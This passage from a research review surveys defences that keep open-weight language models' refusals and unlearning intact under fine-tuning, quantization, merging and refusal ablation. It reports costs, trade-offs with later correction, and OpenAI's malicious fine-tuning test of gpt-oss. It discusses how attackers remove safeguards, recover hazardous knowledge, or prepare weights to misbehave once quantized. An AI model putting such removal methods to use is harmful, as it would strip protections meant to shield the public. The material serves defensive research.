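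Only the fine-tuning result is good evidence of transfer. An earlier fingerprint that did not simulate merging also worked every time after 8-bit quantization and 83% of the time after 50% pruning. Those changes were probably too mild to distinguish the two methods. After fine-tuning, the earlier fingerprint worked only 34% of the time. MergePrint trains the fingerprint to work when the owner's update has a tenth of its normal strength. This gives it a large margin at full strength, so fine-tuning can weaken the fingerprint considerably without removing it. A developer could build a similar margin into refusals, but a model that refuses so strongly might also refuse harmless requests.

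### Random weight perturbations

Instead of choosing particular modifications, a developer can train under random ones. Zeroth-order optimisation does this by testing random shifts of the weights instead of calculating an ordinary gradient. It draws a random direction $v$, measures the loss $f$ a small distance $\beta$ to either side, and estimates the gradient as

$$\frac{f(\theta + \beta v) - f(\theta - \beta v)}{2\beta}\,v.$$

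On average, this equals the gradient of $f_\beta(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_v[f(\theta + \beta v)]$, the mean loss over random shifts of the current weights. In the general objective, $S$ is then a set of random modifications.

In the earlier example, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raises the average loss from 0 to 0.5 at the sharp minimum, but only from 0.02 to 0.025 at the flat one. Training on this average loss therefore favours the flat minimum, as sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) does by training against the worst shift.

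The strongest results for this approach come from unlearning. Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Downgrade to Upgrade*, trained models to forget the Harry Potter books, then either rounded the models' weights to 4 bits or retrained the models for 100 steps on forgotten text. The unlearning training had simulated neither change. In both tests, zeroth-order unlearning left less knowledge to recover than ordinary training did, but it also removed less initially and did more damage to knowledge the model should keep.

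A hybrid method largely avoided this trade-off by alternating between ordinary and zeroth-order steps. It unlearned at least as well as ordinary training and held up better than SAM after both changes. Lang and colleagues found that it had a similar advantage over SAM against relearning when they removed hazardous biology knowledge, even though SAM-based unlearning was designed to resist relearning attacks.

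The same experiments show that a model can resist quantization without resisting fine-tuning. Some optimisers reduce each update to its sign, so every weight moves by the same amount. These optimisers consistently made unlearning more durable under 4-bit rounding but only occasionally helped against relearning. Lang and colleagues think that coarse updates make the model more tolerant of noise. Another possible explanation is that they produce larger weight changes, which are more likely to cross a rounding boundary but which an attacker can still reverse.

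Averaging over random shifts also may not explain the success of zeroth-order unlearning. Lang and colleagues interpolated between models unlearned with different optimisers. Forgetting stayed intact between the sign-based and ordinary models, but not between the zeroth-order and ordinary models. Zeroth-order training had therefore ended in a separate region of weight space, whose location may matter as much as its flatness.

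### Zeroth-order training for refusals

In May 2026, Liu, Wu and colleagues extended the idea to refusals in *Aligned but Fragile*. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 100 steps of ordinary safety training, followed by a short zeroth-order stage. One version of this stage updates only the most sensitive layers, which it finds using quantization, so quantization is not a fully held-out test of that version. The table therefore shows the version that updates all layers. Its figures are attack success rates on HarmBench, as judged by the benchmark's own classifier.

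| Change | Original model | After 100 ordinary steps | After zeroth-order stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 21.0% | 9.0% | 6.7% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 25.7% | 14.7% | 14.0% |
| Random weight noise | 16.7% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Random activation noise | 20.3% | 15.3% | 14.4% |

Ordinary safety training accounts for most of the improvement. It lowered the success rate on the unchanged model from 10.7% to 6.7%, and cut the additional harm caused by 4-bit weights from about 10 points to 2. Training a model more thoroughly to refuse therefore protected it considerably against a change nobody had simulated.

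The zeroth-order stage added much less. With 4-bit weights, the fall from 9.0% to 6.7% is about seven answers if the test had 300 prompts, as the percentages suggest. Two other measures also improved, but when the activations were also rounded to 4 bits, one measure got slightly worse. A control experiment supports the method: ten zeroth-order steps gave lower average success rates than ten additional ordinary steps, so the benefit does not come simply from longer training.

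The result for weight noise fits poorly with the theory. Zeroth-order training simulates random weight noise, yet under the stronger noise, attack success rates were exactly the same before and after training on all three measures. The test noise may have been much larger than the training noise. Even so, it is hard to attribute the gain under quantization to smoothing when smoothing did not help against noise. Liu and colleagues studied quantization and the two kinds of noise, so their results do not show whether the method helps against fine-tuning or refusal ablation.

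### Random shifts and deliberate edits

The case for generic perturbations is that many changes exploit the same weak points in a model. Che and colleagues measured how much hazardous knowledge 11 attacks recovered from 65 unlearned models. Five attacks used prompts, and six changed the weights or activations. Three factors explained 89% of the variation, so a model that resisted one attack often resisted others. Pruning and harmless fine-tuning had effects similar to those of some prompt attacks.

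That finding probably overstates how general robustness is. All 65 models came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and 64 of them were snapshots from training runs with eight unlearning methods, eight from each. Snapshots from the same run naturally have similar strengths and weaknesses. Harmful fine-tuning was also an important exception, since it stood apart from all the other attacks. The better of two harmful fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack in 64 of the 65 models. Testing with fine-tuning therefore gives a cautious estimate of how well a model will resist prompt attacks, but a model that resists them may still fail under fine-tuning.

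The case against rests on the difference between a random direction and a chosen one. Suppose the safety loss is at a minimum with second-derivative matrix $H$, and the model has $d$ weights. Random noise with standard deviation $\rho$ in each weight raises the loss on average by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\rho^2\,\text{tr}(H),$$

where $\text{tr}(H)$ is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. The noise has a total length of about $\rho\sqrt{d}$. A deliberate change of the same length in the most sensitive direction raises the loss by

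$$\tfrac{1}{2}\rho^2\,d\,\lambda_{\max},$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature. If only one direction is sensitive, $\text{tr}(H)$ equals $\lambda_{\max}$, and the deliberate change does $d$ times as much damage. For a model with 8 billion weights, the approximation would break down long before that, but a model can clearly be very stable under noise and fragile under a chosen edit.

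In principle, enough random training would remove this weakness. At a minimum of the loss, no curvature is negative, so the largest curvature, $\lambda_{\max}$, cannot exceed their sum, $\text{tr}(H)$, and making that sum small enough would flatten every direction. In practice, ten zeroth-order steps sample only ten random directions in a space with billions of dimensions, and each is nearly perpendicular to the direction an attacker would choose.

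The experiments on refusals mostly fit this picture. Kaya cites a 2024 study by Peng and colleagues, which found that random changes to a model's weights leave its average safety intact within a region around the original weights. Kaya's tests with shuffled rounding errors suggest that the direction of a change matters as well as its size. Refusal ablation, which removes a single direction, is an extreme case. Other researchers have built models to behave well at full precision and badly once quantized, so even rounding can act like a targeted edit when someone prepares the weights for it.

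Training with random perturbations is a reasonable way to prepare a model for changes not intended to weaken its safety, such as quantization or light fine-tuning on harmless data, but it is a poor substitute for simulating edits designed to remove refusals.

### Changes in sequence

Most of these studies apply one change at a time, but users often combine several. They might fine-tune a model, merge it with another and then quantize the result to run on a laptop. A model that passes a separate test for each change can still fail when the changes are combined.

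In the earlier quantization example, alignment training moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.56, far enough to survive rounding to the nearest 0.1. Fine-tuning on harmless data might then move the weight to 0.54, which keeps two-thirds of the alignment update at full precision. Quantizing the fine-tuned model rounds 0.54 to 0.5 and erases the update. Merging the aligned model in equal shares with an unaligned one would move the weight to 0.53, which also rounds to 0.5. The order of the changes matters too, because if the user quantizes first and then trains a small full-precision adapter on top, the weight starts at 0.6 and the same fine-tuning only lowers it to 0.58.

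Changes can also reinforce each other without any rounding. If two changes move the weights by $d_1$ and $d_2$, the safety loss near a minimum rises by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}d_1^{\top}Hd_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}d_2^{\top}Hd_2 + d_1^{\top}Hd_2.$$

Testing each change alone does not measure the last term. Two equal changes in the same sensitive direction do four times the damage of one, while equal changes in opposite directions cancel.

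Direct evidence is limited and mostly concerns knowledge. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024) applied knowledge editing, unlearning and compression to the same models in sequence. Compression weakened the effects of the other two, unlearning was especially difficult in already compressed models, and the order of the interventions substantially affected the results. These results agree with the later finding that 4-bit rounding can restore unlearned knowledge.

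For refusals, the closest tests combine fine-tuning with quantization. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned aligned models on harmful examples, on a few examples that gave the model a new identity, or on ordinary conversations, then tested their safety after quantization. Standard alignment did not withstand the fine-tuning, however strong it was initially, but their repair method, Q-resafe, kept attack success low. Tan and colleagues also repaired a fine-tuned model while quantizing it. Both methods act after fine-tuning, so neither result shows that protection built in before release survives fine-tuning followed by quantization.

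Quantization also doesn't seem to interfere with a later edit. Kaya cites Chhabra and Khalili (2025), who found that a model's refusal direction survives 8-bit and AWQ quantization, so an edit that works on the original model may well work on the quantized one. Tests that fine-tune, merge and then quantize a model with an alignment-stage defence appear to be rare. Before release, a developer could test these steps in the orders users most often apply them, and could add the combinations that defeat the defence to the modifications simulated in training.

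## What the training costs and how developers use it

Each modification a developer adds to the simulation takes more compute. The training can also make a model less capable, or harder to adapt for legitimate purposes. These drawbacks vary widely between methods, and even between tests of the same method.

### Capability

TAR has the best-documented capability loss. Tamirisa and colleagues measured it with the MMLU knowledge test, excluding subjects related to the knowledge they were removing.

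| Knowledge removed | Undefended | RMU | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 67.3% | 65.8% | 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 68.2% | 67.6% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 68.2% | 66.8% | 60.7% |

TAR lost 10.6 percentage points of general knowledge on average, compared with about 1 for RMU, whose protection fine-tuning removes much more easily. The loss depends heavily on how much weight the developer gives to tamper resistance. In the biosecurity model, lowering that weight from 4 to 1 raised retained general knowledge by almost 8 points, from 54.7% to 62.5%. Accuracy on hazardous questions after the test attacks rose by less than 5 points, from 35.2% to 39.9%, still far below the undefended model's 70.5%.

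The loss of general capability from TAR varies too much between evaluations to give as a single figure. The refusal version of TAR lowered the score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, from 8.1 to 6.3. Hossain and colleagues found a larger loss in a released TAR model, which scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the undefended model. About 8 of those 27 points came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. But when Wang and colleagues trained their own TAR model, it scored 58.6% on MMLU, 3.8 points below the original model and slightly above the three other unlearning methods in the comparison.

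Some defences reduce capability without adding much protection. TamperBench tested the default versions of CTRL, which curates the training data, and T-Vaccine, a variant of Vaccine, on two Llama models. The models' MMLU-Pro scores fell from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09, and malicious fine-tuning still raised their average StrongREJECT scores to at least 0.70. Tuning a defence's settings can reduce the capability loss, which fell from 14 points to 8 for Booster on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 13 to 7 for a version of TAR on the base model.

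When Wang and colleagues added invariant LLM unlearning (ILU) to RMU, it barely affected capability, with the MMLU score going from 57.5% to 57.6%. Adding ILU to NPO lowered the score from 56.7% to 55.5%, or to 51.7% when the penalty used three datasets instead of one.

### Compute

Wang and colleagues report the largest difference in compute, in a comparison on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. TAR took 7,442 minutes, or just over five days, while ILU took 118 minutes. Both averaged 70% forget quality during later fine-tuning. Plain NPO took 15 minutes and averaged 61%, and latent adversarial training took 21 minutes and averaged 64%.

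That comparison used only harmless fine-tuning tasks, where TAR's heavy computation is hardest to justify because TAR simulates deliberate attacks. Equal scores after training on news articles or film reviews don't establish that ILU would resist those attacks equally well.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* reports much smaller differences for refusal training.

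| Training | Time (hours) | Total GPU memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 1.00 | 35 |
| Vaccine | 1.33 | 36 |
| PATCHER, parallel | 1.55 | 91 |
| PATCHER | 2.25 | 44 |
| TAR | 2.50 | 71 |
| Booster | 3.32 | 54 |

TAR appears to need little compute here mainly because the researchers used a shortened version of its training. They ran out of memory when they tried to train TAR on Llama3-8B, so they used the released model instead. Tamirisa and colleagues trained theirs on eight data-centre GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, and had to move part of the optimiser's data off the GPUs during every simulated attack. They list the compute needed to scale to larger models as a limitation.

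PATCHER also takes longer if it computes new attacks more often. Computing one every 200 defence steps instead of every 1,000 halved the AdvBench attack success rate, but with the same number of defence steps, it would require 22,500 attack steps instead of 4,500. If an attack step takes as long as a step of ordinary training, the total time would rise from 2.25 hours to about 3.5. That seems reasonable for a one-off procedure, though each extra learning rate or optimiser in the simulation would add more time.

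### Learning harmless tasks

Most of the evidence suggests that defended models can still learn ordinary tasks. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Zephyr-7B-beta on six such tasks, and average accuracy was 82.5% for the original model, 82.4% after RMU and 82.3% after RMU with ILU. In the Llama-3 comparison, TAR had the highest average, at 86.2%, followed by ILU at 85.8% and plain NPO at 85.5%. The researchers trained each model until its accuracy levelled off, so a model that learned more slowly could still reach the same average. During training, accuracy with ILU was generally at least as high as without it.

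Tamirisa and colleagues' test with economics texts is harder to interpret. Their TAR models gained 4 to 5 points in economics, but the researchers did not report how much an undefended model gained from the same training.

The clearest drawback is that these models may learn less from LoRA, the method that users with little hardware are most likely to choose. After full fine-tuning on a mixture that included school maths problems, the PATCHER model solved 29.6% of the test problems. With LoRA at the same learning rate, it solved only 16.6% at rank 32 and 20.0% at rank 128, and Booster's score fell even more. The PATCHER paper suggests that a model trained to be unaffected by small weight changes may not learn enough from low-rank updates. The low learning rate could be partly responsible, since LoRA at that rate also failed to remove refusals from a model with ordinary safety training.

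Booster also did badly with other harmless data. After fine-tuning on a mixture that included general instructions, it scored 14.6% on MMLU, below the 25% expected from guessing. It probably often failed to give a valid answer. PATCHER scored 41.9%, and ordinary safety training scored 35.7%.

### Resisting harm and accepting correction

A model that resisted all retraining would keep its faults. It might refuse harmless medical questions, repeat an outdated fact or contain a hidden behaviour that someone planted through its training data. Developers usually fix such problems by fine-tuning. A defence that blocks harmful changes but allows corrections has to distinguish the two by their data or by the direction of their gradients.

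Work on these defences mostly treats the conflict as a problem for honest users who want to teach a model new tasks. Rosati and colleagues, for instance, make it optional for a defended model to stay trainable. Tamirisa and colleagues come closer to the problem of correction. When TAR keeps an attacker from recovering hazardous knowledge, the attacked model also does poorly on other subjects. They consider this acceptable because keeping the model useful is the attacker's problem, but they warn that an honest user whose data happened to include some restricted material could also end up with a poor model. A hospital that fine-tunes on microbiology papers might have this problem.

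In the two-weight example used for SEAM, a correction can also trigger the defence. SEAM turned the harmful gradient to $(-0.8, 0.6)$, and the gradient of the ordinary loss was $(1, 0)$. Suppose the model refuses too many harmless chemistry questions, and the gradient for correcting this is $(-0.6, 0.8)$. Its cosine similarity with the harmful gradient is 0.96, because both kinds of training teach the model to answer questions about chemicals. A correction step at a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weights by $(0.06, -0.08)$, which lowers the correction loss by 0.1 but raises the ordinary loss by 0.06. That is three-quarters of the 0.08 rise that an attack step would cause at the same learning rate.

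Real corrections may overlap with attacks in much the same way. A defence strong enough to block the ten harmless-looking examples that made GPT-3.5 Turbo obedient might also block an attempt to make an overcautious model more helpful. Corrections that add refusals should conflict less with these defences, since they push the model in the same direction as the defence.

The original developer can get around this problem by keeping an undefended copy, correcting it and applying the defence again. Tamirisa and colleagues did something similar when they cleaned TAR's training data and trained new models. Each correction requires a full training run, so a method that takes two hours is much easier to maintain than one that takes five days. People who have only the released weights cannot do this, although being able to fix a model without its developer is one of the main reasons to publish weights.

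Few experiments directly measure how hard defended models are to correct. The harmless tasks in the TAR, ILU and PATCHER experiments mostly teach a model something new rather than reverse behaviour it learned during alignment. The closest evidence may be that Gradient Immunity blocked up to 31% of the safe examples in one dataset. A better test would be to plant a known fault, such as refusing harmless questions about one common drug, before applying the defence, and then count the training steps needed to remove it with and without the defence.

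### Fine-tuning for harm before release

Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous the model could become without its safeguards. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues call the procedure malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software and at least a million dollars' worth of GPU time, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch.

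In one part of the procedure, the researchers continued reinforcement learning on gpt-oss-120b with a reward for complying with unsafe requests. Refusal rates fell to nearly zero, and with some tuning the model kept its scores on general benchmarks.

In the other part, the researchers tried to increase the model's dangerous abilities. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols with errors that another OpenAI model, o3, had inserted for the model being trained to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking competition problems, with access to a terminal.

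Fine-tuning greatly improved the model's results on some biology tests. On one set of free-response questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above human experts. It still did worse than experts at finding errors in protocols. Overall, the fine-tuned model fell below o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" risk level in both fields. It was slightly better at biology than other open-weight models, and in external tests by the non-profit SecureBio it scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing. Wallace and colleagues say the results contributed to the decision to release the model.

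The comparison with other open-weight models probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because OpenAI did not give the others the same malicious training. But the study may understate the risk in another way, because it measures what one team could achieve with 2025 methods, and the weights will still be available to anyone who finds better methods. It also covers only biology and cybersecurity, so a model that passes could still help with fraud or harassment once it no longer refuses.

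OpenAI had also cut several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining data by about half, which seems to have had little effect. The model's biology scores were about what its general ability would predict, judging by o4-mini, a similar model trained without that reduction. Filtering worked better for O'Brien and colleagues, who removed nearly all the relevant documents. A model trained on half of the documents on a subject may still learn most of the facts, since many facts appear in more than one document.

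### What developers report

Malicious fine-tuning before release was not common practice when OpenAI did it. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed what three other developers had disclosed and found no sign that any had tested its models with the safeguards removed. Meta reported assessing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but did not publish its methods or results. Alibaba's report on Qwen-2.5 had a short section on refusals, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluations for R1.

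Dombrowski and colleagues also explain why testing only the released version can mislead. They estimate a model's usable dangerous ability by multiplying its accuracy on questions about hazardous subjects by the share of dangerous requests it answers. A model with 70% accuracy that answers 5% of such requests scores 0.035. If fine-tuning makes it answer 95%, the score rises to 0.665, although the model has learned nothing new. In the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, the gap between the scores before and after fine-tuning widened as models got larger.

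In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), the AI company Thinking Machines described a similar test for its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company reports that it fine-tuned versions of both to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on weapons-related and cybersecurity tasks. The fine-tuned versions were about as capable as existing open-weight models, so the company concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk. The test appears to have been narrower than OpenAI's, since the company describes training the models to comply but not training them to improve their dangerous skills.

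Both companies based their decisions partly on which models were already available. If each new model is allowed to be about as dangerous as the most dangerous one already published, small increases could add up to a large one without any release failing the test. Thinking Machines acknowledges that matching existing models is not enough by itself, and expects the balance to change as its models approach the frontier.

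Neither company claims that its released model is tamper-resistant. Such claims come from researchers who applied TAR and similar methods to existing models such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct. OpenAI itself removed the refusals from gpt-oss, and Thinking Machines states that refusals cannot be a lasting safeguard in an open-weight model. Thinking Machines is instead interested in removing specialist knowledge through data filtering or later training, which it describes as an open research question. It also proposes releasing models in stages, with monitored access and hosted fine-tuning before the weights become public. During those stages it can still watch for misuse and withdraw access.

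No common standard requires developers to do any of this. Centre for Future Generations' *Can open weight models ever be safe* notes that developers alone make release decisions, and that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without refusals have appeared since its release. The UK AI Security Institute points out that auditors who can only send prompts to a model cannot assess the risks from modifying it, and that full access lets them estimate worst-case harm better. In July 2026, the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* called for developers to test models' resistance to refusal ablation before releasing the weights. A strict pass mark would be hard to meet, since even the Llama model that Kuo and colleagues trained to resist ablation answered most harmful requests after ablation.
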